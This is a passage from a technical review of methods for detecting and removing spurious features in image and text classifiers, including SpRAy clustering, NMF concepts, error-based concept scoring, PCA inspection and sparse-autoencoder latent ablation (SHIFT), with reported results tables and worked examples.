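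The contour isn't obviously spurious, since brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease and doctors use brain volume as a marker. A test on scans from two Austrian studies strengthens the case against relying on it. The network trained on stripped scans fell to 72.9%, while the one trained on unstripped scans stayed about the same, at 72.3%. Stripping had also shifted the measured brain volumes between the original and the Austrian data. The contour may therefore be a real sign of disease that skull-stripping makes unreliable across datasets.

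This finding rested mainly on comparing networks trained on different versions of the scans, and SpRAy played only a small part. SpRAy also found a cluster of maps that were bright in the skull, although Alzheimer's disease affects the brain. These maps came from a network trained on unstripped black-and-white scans. Tinauer and colleagues call this an unexpected strategy but report no test of whether the network's decisions depended on the skull.

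### A test with known cues

To measure how well SpRAy sorts images by a cue, someone has to know the right answer in advance. Delzer and Bender arranged this in 2026 with five image datasets:

- **Squares:** synthetic images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** face photographs with an added watermark whose opacity is the cue.
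- **CelebA Blond:** the usual hair-colour task, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the cue.

For every dataset except Follicles, they drew 1,000 images, half from each class, and made two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two minority groups of 10 images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly on the cue and the other was split 98 to 2, which left one minority group of 10. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They left Follicles at its natural proportions.

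The ResNet-18 networks trained on each version by ERM were usually heavily biased, with a worst-group accuracy of 1.8% on symmetric Squares. Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to sort the training and validation images by cue and compared the result with the true labels. They report the accuracy within each SpRAy group, which the previous section called precision. This accuracy and the group sizes together give the number of the 10 true members that SpRAy found.

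| Dataset and version | Minority group | Images SpRAy placed in it | Share correct | True members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | dark square, dark background | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | bright square, bright background | 11 | 81.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Squares, asymmetric | bright square, dark background | 9 | 100% | 9 of 10 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | not smiling, opaque watermark | 30 | 20.0% | 6 of 10 |
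| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | smiling, transparent watermark | 12 | 58.3% | 7 of 10 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | one group | no usable labels | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | healthy tissue | no usable labels | – | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | cancerous tissue | 11 | 72.7% | 8 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | cancerous tissue | 11 | 81.8% | 9 of 10 |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | all groups | no usable labels | – | – |

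SpRAy labeled background brightness almost perfectly and failed completely on gender. The 20% for watermarks is poor if the labels will train another model, but less of a problem for someone looking for a cue, since 6 of the 30 images have the unusual watermark, compared with 2% of unsmiling faces overall. On Follicles, accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5% across the four groups, but these figures deserve less weight because the label comparison counts 660 large growing follicles, while the dataset description gives only 459.

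The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender because SpRAy had found the tag on the horse photographs. But their watermark was harder to find. It appeared in every photograph and varied only in opacity, whereas the tag was present in a fifth of the horse photographs and absent from the rest. The exceptions also made up only 2% of a class. A more even split didn't guarantee success, though. In asymmetric Camelyon17, half the healthy images came from each of the two hospitals, but SpRAy's labels for its two groups were only 71.3% and 64.5% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

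Even these results took a lot of manual work. The team tried four automatic clustering algorithms on SpRAy's coordinates, and only DBSCAN ever produced clusters that matched the cue well enough to be useful, and then only occasionally. A likely reason is the difference in size between a group of 10 images and a group of 490. So the team plotted the coordinates in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand in a viewer called ViRelAy. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have drawn the same clusters.

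### Clusters on a different cue

In two of the failures, SpRAy formed clear clusters based on a different feature. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these images happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, the plots often showed faces grouped by background colour instead of gender.

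Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for hospital and gender, but the results are worth investigating for someone searching without a particular cue in mind. The black bar has nothing to do with cancer, yet in that dataset it appeared only with healthy tissue. It is the kind of unplanned artefact a search should find. Background colour may likewise have correlated with hair colour in the 1,000 faces the team happened to draw.

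They did not follow up either lead, so it is unknown whether the networks relied on the bar or the background. A cluster shows only that some maps resemble one another. Images with similar content can have similar maps, especially at inner layers, even if that content had little effect on the decision. A conspicuous artefact can also hide a subtler one, as the black bar seems to have hidden the colour cast. In that case, one could set aside the images with the conspicuous artefact and run the analysis again.

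### Choices that change the clusters

Of SpRAy's many settings, the layer that supplies the attribution scores mattered most in Delzer and Bender's tests. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated bright and dark backgrounds into two clear clusters, while the penultimate layer broke the majority group into fragments that matched the background less well. For the more complex images, the penultimate layer or the one before it usually worked best. This fits the common view that early layers represent simple properties, such as brightness, and later layers represent more complex ones. But someone who doesn't know the cue can't tell how complex it is, so they have to try several layers.

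Shrinking the maps before clustering removes noise and small differences in position, but it can also erase a small tag that occupies only a few pixels of the original map. If the first run shows nothing, the analysis is worth repeating at a higher resolution.

The alignment of the maps can matter as much as their resolution. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy to networks trained on a different kind of brain scan, which reflects the amount of iron in the tissue. They clustered each network's maps twice, first as they were and then after warping every brain to a standard template. For a network trained on skull-stripped scans, the unwarped maps fell into groups that seemed to reflect the brain's outline and volume. Those groups merged after warping, which had removed the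 differences in shape that would have pointed to a possible shortcut.

Warping had the opposite effect on a second network, which the team had trained to keep its relevance inside the brain. That network's maps separated largely into patients and healthy people only after warping. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy (77.0% and 75.9%), so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Neither version of the maps is right in general, and a cluster that appears in only one of them may be informative.

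The number of eigenvectors determines how much detail the clustering retains. A small number can isolate a single dominant cue, but Delzer and Bender suspect that more are needed for a cue such as gender, which consists of many smaller features like beards, make-up and hairstyle.

They viewed the result with t-SNE and UMAP, which flatten many coordinates into a two-dimensional plot. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to split the majority group into several islands, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. t-SNE often arranged the images in a smooth gradient from one value of the cue to the other, without a clear boundary. Each method has a setting for the size of the neighbourhood it is meant to preserve, and the best results came from a perplexity of 10 to 70 for t-SNE and 5 to 60 neighbours for UMAP. Groups that were clearly separate in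 one plot were usually separate in the others. An island that appears in only one plot, and whose images look no different from those in the next island, is probably a product of the settings.

The appearance of individual maps was a poor guide to any of these choices. Maps that were easy to read often led to useless clusters on CelebA, and rather ugly maps led to very good ones on Squares. Good clusters seem to depend on maps being consistent within a group and different between groups.

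### What the labels were worth for repairing the model

Delzer and Bender wanted the labels mainly as input for methods that correct a biased model. They ran four such methods with the true labels and again with SpRAy's, and added a fifth that needs no group labels. One of the four, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Two others belong to the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family, which uses the labels to find a concept vector for the cue. P-ClArC removes that vector's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

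The table gives the average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. Each figure is a mean over the five cases in which SpRAy produced enough labels to use: both versions of Squares, symmetric CelebA Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17, and Follicles.

| Correction | With true labels | With SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
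| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (no group labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

On these averages, SpRAy's labels preserved most of the gain for every method except DFR. However, the averages exclude the cases where SpRAy failed and obscure some drops in accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network had a worst-group accuracy of 42.1%. With true labels, P-ClArC raised it to 65.3% and Group DRO to 75.6%. With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC lowered it to 32.2% and Group DRO to 38.6%. SpRAy found 9 of the 10 minority images in that dataset, so the drops may have come from its many wrong labels among the healthy images.

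Some of the differences are noise. Group DRO did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones on symmetric Squares (64.2% compared with 61.3%), and chance is the only plausible explanation. The team chose each method's settings by average group accuracy on the validation set, where most minority groups had two images, so a single image changed the accuracy of such a group by 50 points. Wrong labels made this selection even less reliable. On CelebA Smiling, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's, even though one of its 20 best candidates on the validation set would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels.

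The results for DFR probably understate what last-layer retraining can do. On most datasets, DFR had only 32 images to learn from, eight per group, all from the network's original training data. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so retraining had little loss left to reduce. On symmetric Squares, average group accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%, even with true labels. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them. Retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7% and worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Delzer and Bender expect that held-out images would have helped, but they wanted every method to use the same data.

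Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the best method overall, does not use SpRAy. It slightly alters an image to change the network's answer, and an expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The method had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases with true labels, though it did not improve results on asymmetric Camelyon17. One caveat is that Bender helped develop the method, and another is that a network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert in the experiments.

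The altered images can also help find spurious features. In one of them, the person's mouth stayed the same while the watermark became bolder, and the network's answer changed from "not smiling" to "smiling". A person can spot the cue by comparing such a pair of images, without clustering.

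## Splitting activations into concepts and ranking them

Clustering puts each image in a single group, even if the network used both the bird and the water behind it. Another approach treats an image's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors for recognisable properties such as "sea" or "webbed feet". Someone looking for spurious features then has a short list of concepts to check, and needs a way to decide which are suspicious.

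Some methods require a person to supply the concepts. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built a library of 170 concepts, including "stripes", "snow" and "blurriness", and learned each from about 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. For each misclassified image, they looked for a few concepts whose addition or removal would correct the network's answer. For example, adding "stripes" might correct the answer for a zebra misclassified as an African hunting dog. The method identified cues that the researchers had planted, but it can't find cues that aren't in the library.

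### Factoring activations into concept vectors

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) produces concept vectors without any concept labels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply it to one class at a time:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut patches out of these images, enlarge each patch to the network's input size, and compute its activations at a chosen layer.
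3. Stack the activations into a matrix A, with one row for each of the n patches and one column for each of the p units.
4. Choose a number of concepts r, and find matrices U (n × r) and W (p × r), with no negative entries, that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², which is half the sum of squared differences between A and its reconstruction.

The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U contains the coefficients for one patch. Suppose a layer has three units, and the factorisation returns (2, 1, 0) for vegetation and (0, 1, 3) for a bird. A patch with activations (4, 5, 9) is then 2 times vegetation plus 3 times bird. A person works out what a concept represents by looking at the patches with the largest coefficients for it. For a new image, one keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations.

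The first step uses the network's predictions instead of the true labels because the aim is to learn what the network treats as a landbird. Fel, Picard and colleagues warn that selecting only correctly classified images could leave out important biases.

Banning negative entries suits layers that end in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It also makes the parts easier to interpret, since a patch can contain some sea or none but not a negative amount. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several other methods minimise the same reconstruction error under different constraints. They compared three of them on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. Instability measures how much the concept vectors change between subsets of the data. Lower values are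 better in both columns.

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | concept vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | no negative entries | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| K-means clustering | one concept per input | 0.66 | 0.08 |

NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA and is much more stable. K-means is even more stable, but it can't represent a patch that shows both a bird and reeds.

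Using more concepts helps account for a network's predictions, but with too many, NMF may spread one cue over several vectors, none of which represents it clearly. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of NMF with 5 to 50 concepts on ImageNet and another photograph collection. The concepts accounted for the network's predictions much better as their number rose to 25, and only slightly better after that.

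Some evidence suggests that people can discover a bias from such concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues showed volunteers a biased classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, and asked them to predict its answers on new images. By the third session, volunteers who saw only images and predictions were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those given the best type of heatmap and 95.5% for those given CRAFT's concepts. On a harder task with two species of fox, however, CRAFT's concepts lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 49.4%.

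To rank concepts by importance, CRAFT randomly scales down their coefficients and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score each concept accounts for. On Waterbirds, CRAFT would rank both the bird and the background highly for a network that uses both, so a person would still have to separate core features from spurious ones.

### Scoring concepts by the model's errors

Vitry and colleagues use the network's errors to make that separation. They start with NMF concepts for a class and a held-out set with ordinary class labels. The procedure for the waterbird class is as follows.

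1. Collect the false negatives (waterbirds that the network calls landbirds) and the false positives (landbirds that it calls waterbirds).
2. For each of these images, compute the activations a and the cross-entropy loss L for the correct label.
3. Take one gradient step on the activations towards the right answer, a′ = a − d∇ₐL, where d is the step size, and set any negative values to zero. The network's weights don't change.
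4. Compute the concept coefficients for a and a′, and count a concept as active if its coefficient is above zero.
5. Score each concept k by S_k = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is the share of false negatives in which k is active after the step minus the share in which it was active before. E_FP is the share of false positives in which k was active before the step minus the share in which it is active after. The score therefore ranges from −1 to 1 and is high for concepts that the step tends to add to false negatives and remove from false positives.

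The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the water. A landbird that the network calls a waterbird probably has water behind it. Here is an invented example with 40 false negatives and 20 false positives:

| Concept | Active in false negatives, before → after | Active in false positives, before → after | E_FN | E_FP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
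| Sea | 8 → 38 | 18 → 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Webbed feet | 30 → 36 | 5 → 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The argument fails if the errors have other causes. When reeds hide half of a waterbird, the missing evidence may be the bird itself, so the gradient step would add a core concept. If many errors are like this, a core concept can get a high score.

The gradient may also contribute less than it seems to. Vitry and colleagues take the activations just before the final linear classifier. With two classes, the gradient there points along the difference between the two classes' weights for every false negative, and only its length varies. They also set d to 20,000, which probably makes the step much larger than the original activations. If so, a′ is almost the same for every false negative, and the score depends mainly on which concepts were active before the step.

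If the step always switches a concept on in false negatives and off in false positives, the concept's score is ½(1 + q_FP − q_FN), where q_FP and q_FN are the shares of false positives and false negatives in which it was active before the step. To score above 0.55, q_FP only has to exceed q_FN by more than 10 percentage points. This would explain why the scores on Colored MNIST became more reliable as the step size grew and then levelled off. It also suggests a simple baseline, which is to compare how often each concept that supports the class appears in false positives and in false negatives.

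### Results on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class and patches of about 50 pixels. Concepts above the threshold of 0.55 consistently showed mostly background, which filled more than 80% of their top patches on average. An automatic image labeler described the patches for one landbird concept as "bamboo", and those for one waterbird concept as "wave" and "sea". Someone who had never thought about backgrounds could see from these labels that the model may be relying on them.

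The vegetation and open-water concepts appeared consistently across ten runs with different random seeds. A concept for autumn leaves appeared in about half of the runs, and one for coastlines in about a fifth. A single run can therefore miss a less prominent version of the cue.

To test whether the flagged concepts mattered, the team subtracted them from the activations, scaled the result back to its original length, and passed it to the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% without retraining. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the gain seems to depend on which concepts were removed. Just Train Twice reaches a much higher 86.7%, but it trains a new, larger network and needs group labels for tuning.

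On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts matched the colours well, but suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%. Random suppression lowered it further, to 11.1%. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the colour directions also carried information about the digit's shape.

The method never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose assigned colour was grey. The network may have encoded grey only weakly, as a default. NMF can only add parts together, so it cannot directly represent a shortcut that consists of the absence of a feature.

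The method also falsely flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts per network when the training images had no link between colour and digit. None scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have excluded them, but someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know where to set it.

### Low correlation with gender on CelebA

The concepts flagged on CelebA, whose removal raised worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points, matched the gender labels only weakly. Vitry and colleagues measured the link with the Matthews correlation coefficient, whose absolute value is 0 for unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 for a perfect match. The flagged concepts averaged 0.163 on CelebA, barely above the 0.124 of the other concepts. On Waterbirds, the link to the background labels averaged 0.389 for the flagged concepts and 0.154 for the others.

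A small patch of a face can show lips, eye make-up, a hairline or a length of hair, each of which carries some information about gender, but it can hardly show gender as a whole. The flagged concepts covered all of these features. One concept for "not blond" responded to the colour and darkness of the background, and its correlation with gender was 0.318. A network could rely on several such cues without having any single direction for gender.

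Other work makes hair a plausible candidate. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reports that a CelebA gender classifier relied on how much hair was visible and was less confident about women with less visible hair. That classifier had a different task, but the finding suggests that the amount of visible hair is easy to learn from these photographs and strongly correlated with gender.

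Some of the flagged concepts may not be spurious, because they show hair colour, the core feature of this task. The "blond" concept that seems to track long hair also shows blond hair, and one of the "not blond" concepts shows only dark hair. Suppressing evidence of dark hair would make the network predict "blond" more often, and that alone would improve its accuracy on blond men.

The accuracies fit this explanation fairly well. Accuracy on the worse class, which must be blond because overall accuracy is high, rose from 81.3% to 86.4%, while overall accuracy fell slightly. Errors fell by about 27% in that class but by only about 18% in the worst group. If the method had mainly removed a gender shortcut, we would expect errors to fall by a larger percentage in the worst group. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the search failed, but the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that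 it found a different shortcut. Photographs of short blond hair and long dark hair would help separate length from colour.

### The need for labels and errors

The score requires correct class labels and enough errors on held-out data. Vitry and colleagues note that it works best with many misclassified examples, and that a very accurate network may need stress tests or data from a different source to expose its failures. On Colored MNIST, the scores were less certain when the held-out set had the same correlation as the training set, because few of the errors went against the correlation. The held-out images don't need to be balanced, but some must contain the cue, or NMF will have no patches to form the concept from.

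Some shortcuts cause no errors on the available data. If bird feeders appear only in photographs of hummingbirds, a network that predicts "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder gets all of those photographs right. Finding this shortcut before deployment requires ranking concepts without starting from errors.

### Principal components inspected by a person

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet this way. They took the activations φ(x) just before the last layer and multiplied each one by its weight for class k, which gives ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x). The entries of ψ_k(x) add up to the score for class k, apart from a constant. For example, activations (2, 1, 0) and weights (0.5, 3, 1) give weighted activations (1, 3, 0), which contribute 4 to the score. If a unit has zero weight for the class, its weighted activation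 is always zero, even if its original activation varies a lot.

The team then applied PCA to the weighted activations of the training images in each class. PCA finds directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Direction l contributes

α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

to the class score, where ψ̄_k is the class average and ⟨1, v_l⟩ is the sum of the entries of v_l. These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score. A component is therefore part of the network's calculation for the class, whereas an NMF concept is part of an approximation.

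To choose which components to inspect, the team first took the 128 with the most variance in each class. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to make α_l as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If the network confidently labels an image of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", that suggests the feeder alone is enough to produce the label. Generating these images requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, because images generated with an ordinary network would look like noise.

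A machine learning researcher then looked at the ten components for each class, or 10,000 in all. For each component, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person's check reduced the number to 322, across 233 classes.

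The features included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. The researcher had no list of expected cues, so finding these features is better evidence of open-ended discovery than recovering the background in Waterbirds.

Neuhaus and colleagues also collected real photographs that showed a cue without the class object, 75 for each of 100 features. Ordinary networks often assigned these to the class too, so the shortcuts were not unique to the robust network. However, the team had kept only photographs that at least two of four networks assigned to the class. The photographs therefore show that a feeder can make a network predict "hummingbird", but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

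Neuhaus and colleagues compare their search with an earlier one by Singla and Feizi, which inspected the five most influential single units per class and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The count was higher partly because a feature didn't have to be enough to trigger the class on its own. The leading units for a class often responded to very similar images, and the search missed the feeder. PCA directions are at right angles to one another, so they are more likely to pick out different subsets of the images.

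PCA can miss cues that appear in every image of a class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that subtracting the class average removes whatever the images have in common, so a feeder in every hummingbird photograph might not produce a component. NMF doesn't subtract the average, so it could still return the feeder as a concept.

### Weight compared with co-occurrence

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to replace the person's judgement with a rule. They study vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and extract concepts with a cross-layer transcoder. This transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces part of the network's computation with only a few features active at a time. Its learned weights measure how strongly one feature promotes another in a later layer, regardless of the input. They call the features and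 these connections a concept circuit.

For each class, they choose the late feature with the most influence on the class score. They then compare the weight from each earlier feature to this target with how often the two are active together in images of the class. The rule sorts the earlier features into three types:

| Weight to the target | Active together in images of the class | Interpretation |
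|---|---|---|
| High | Often | causal |
| High | Rarely | spurious |
| Low | Often | shared with other classes |

The images come from three datasets, to reduce the influence of any one dataset's quirks. The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. These two classes are the only examples in the paper, and Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the rule is right for other classes, and a person still has to interpret the features it flags.

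The rule also assumes that spurious features are rare in images of the class. If the comparison images had the same correlation as the Waterbirds training set, water would have a high weight and occur often, and the rule would classify it as causal. The method therefore needs images with a weaker correlation, and these are hard to choose without knowing the spurious feature.

A high weight between features that are rarely active together can also be an artefact. Chen and colleagues warn of this, and multiply each weight by the frequency of joint activity when they build the circuit, so a weight of 5 between features that are active together in 4% of cases becomes 0.2. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, disabling the ten top-ranked concepts lowered one network's accuracy from 60% to 22% when the ranking used the adjusted weights, but only to 48% when it used the raw ones. Raw weights are least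 trustworthy for the features that the rule classifies as spurious, so each of these features needs a separate test of whether the network relies on it.

Chen and colleagues also used concept circuits to correct a classifier on Waterbirds, raising its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. They chose which features to disable by comparing circuits for training images with water backgrounds to circuits for those with land backgrounds. Because they had to know the cue and sort images by it, the experiment is evidence about removing a known shortcut, not discovering one.

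## Inspecting sparse-autoencoder latents and ablating the irrelevant ones

Scoring concepts by a classifier's errors doesn't work when the classifier makes none, as can happen on the Bias in Bios training set of male professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues developed a method for this situation called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person inspects the sparse-autoencoder latents that most affect the classifier's output and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task. That person has to understand the task but doesn't need to suspect a particular cue. The method can only find cues that the autoencoder has learned to represent.

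### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, whose strength depends on the input. For an activation vector x, the strength of latent i is

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i),

and the SAE's reconstruction of x is

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b.

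Here v_i is the latent's direction, and the SAE learns v_i, w_i, c_i and b during training. The reconstruction isn't perfect, so x = x̂ + ε(x), where ε(x) is the part of the activations that the dictionary misses. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which drives most strengths to zero. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer latents active on each input. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the K strongest latents.

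Suppose a layer with three units has activations (3, 4, 2.5) for a word in a nurse's biography. An SAE might reconstruct them as 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which stands for feminine pronouns, plus 2 times (0, 0, 1), which stands for hospitals. The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.5). Ablating the pronoun latent subtracts its contribution, (3, 4, 0), from the original activations and passes (0, 0, 2.5) to the rest of the network.

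SAEs differ from the NMF concepts of the previous section mainly in scale. NMF finds ten or so concepts for one class, while an SAE usually learns more latents than the layer has units, in a single training run on general data. Marks and colleagues gave each SAE 64 latents per unit and trained it on about two billion tokens (words and word fragments). Anyone studying a classifier built on the same language model can reuse these SAEs. With so many latents, a narrow property like "feminine pronouns" has a good chance of getting its own, but nobody can read through them all, so SHIFT has to rank them first.

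### What a latent's top examples show

To interpret a latent, researchers run many texts through the model and read the passages where the latent is most active. The interface that Marks and colleagues used shades the active words in these passages. It also lists the tokens that activate the latent most and the tokens whose predicted probability changes most when the latent is ablated. Those changes show how the latent affects the model's predictions. For example, a gender latent might be active on "she" and "her" in biographies of women and make other words associated with women more likely.

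Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of such displays from 0 to 100. Latents that mattered to the Bias in Bios classifier averaged 81.5, while individual neurons that mattered to it averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, so ranking latents by importance to the classifier before reading them probably helps.

The raters often described a latent by the subject of its passages, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Someone who does this could easily miss a shortcut based on punctuation or formatting.

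Descriptions written by language models instead of people can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one). Yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". It is safer to look at the passages themselves before deciding whether a latent is relevant.

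### SHIFT step by step

1. **Train the classifier.** Marks and colleagues ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and averaged the activations of its penultimate layer over all tokens. They trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The language model itself didn't change.
2. **Rank the latents.** They had SAEs at many points in the language model. For each latent, they estimated how much the classifier's loss m, the negative log probability of the correct profession, would change if the latent's strength were zero. The simplest estimate is −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i. If a latent has strength 3 and the gradient is −0.2, ablating it should raise the loss by about 0.6. For better accuracy, they used gradients at ten points between the actual strength and zero. They added up the effects over the tokens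 of each biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the latents with large effects. There were 67 of them.
3. **Judge relevance.** They read the top examples for each of the 67 latents, taken from a general collection of text, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. These included latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. **Ablate.** They set the strengths of those 55 latents to zero whenever the classifier ran.
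5. **Retrain, if desired.** They trained the linear classifier again on the same biased data, with the 55 latents still ablated.

The ranking formula only estimates the effect of removing a latent, and the actual effect can differ. The judging step uses extra unlabeled text but no further biographies, and no step uses gender labels.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on their balanced set. Gender accuracy in the table is the share of biographies for which the prediction matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as a prediction of "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

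| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablation of 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablation of 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
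| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns imply that the original classifier was right for 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. It usually classified people in the latter two groups by their gender rather than their profession. After SHIFT the two accuracies were 92.5% and 84.5%, and after retraining they were 95.1% and 91.1%.

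The retraining result is more impressive because the training data still contained no male nurses or female professors. The classifier could have gone back to using gender if the ablation had left a strong gender signal. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

Concept bottleneck probing did less well. It lets a classifier use only measures of how closely the text matches a set of concept vectors. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because hardly any were interpretable. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to ablate, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

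SHIFT seems to have beaten the ablation of latents chosen with gender labels by 13 points in worst-group accuracy, but this comparison deserves little weight. With groups of equal size, the three figures for the label-based choice can't all be correct, because they would require an accuracy above 100% in one group.

Unlike the judges, a reader might not know that gender is the cue, but might still notice it. Of the 67 latents on the list, 82% were irrelevant, and if most of those concerned gender, the pattern would have been hard to miss. A cue that accounted for only two or three latents would have been much easier to overlook.

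### Spurious Correlation Removal

Having a person read latents is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated SHIFT as a test called Spurious Correlation Removal, which later became part of a larger benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The test starts with the same kind of biased profession classifier as SHIFT but chooses the latents differently.

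A second linear classifier, or probe, learns to predict gender from the activations. Each latent then gets the score

I_i = (v_i · p)(f̄_i,women − f̄_i,men),

where p is the probe's weight vector and the f̄ terms are the latent's average strengths in biographies of women and men. If v_i · p is 0.5 and the average strengths are 2.0 and 0.4, the score is 0.8. A latent that is equally active for both genders scores zero, whatever its direction. The test ablates the latents with the largest absolute scores, usually 20 of them, and measures the profession classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. The final score is

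S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. In an invented case where these accuracies are 0.62, 0.80 and 0.93, the score is 0.18/0.31 = 0.58. The ablation has closed 58% of the gap. Applied to the profession accuracies of Marks and colleagues, the same formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT and 1.00 with retraining, although the retrained classifier was still 2.9 points behind in the worst group.

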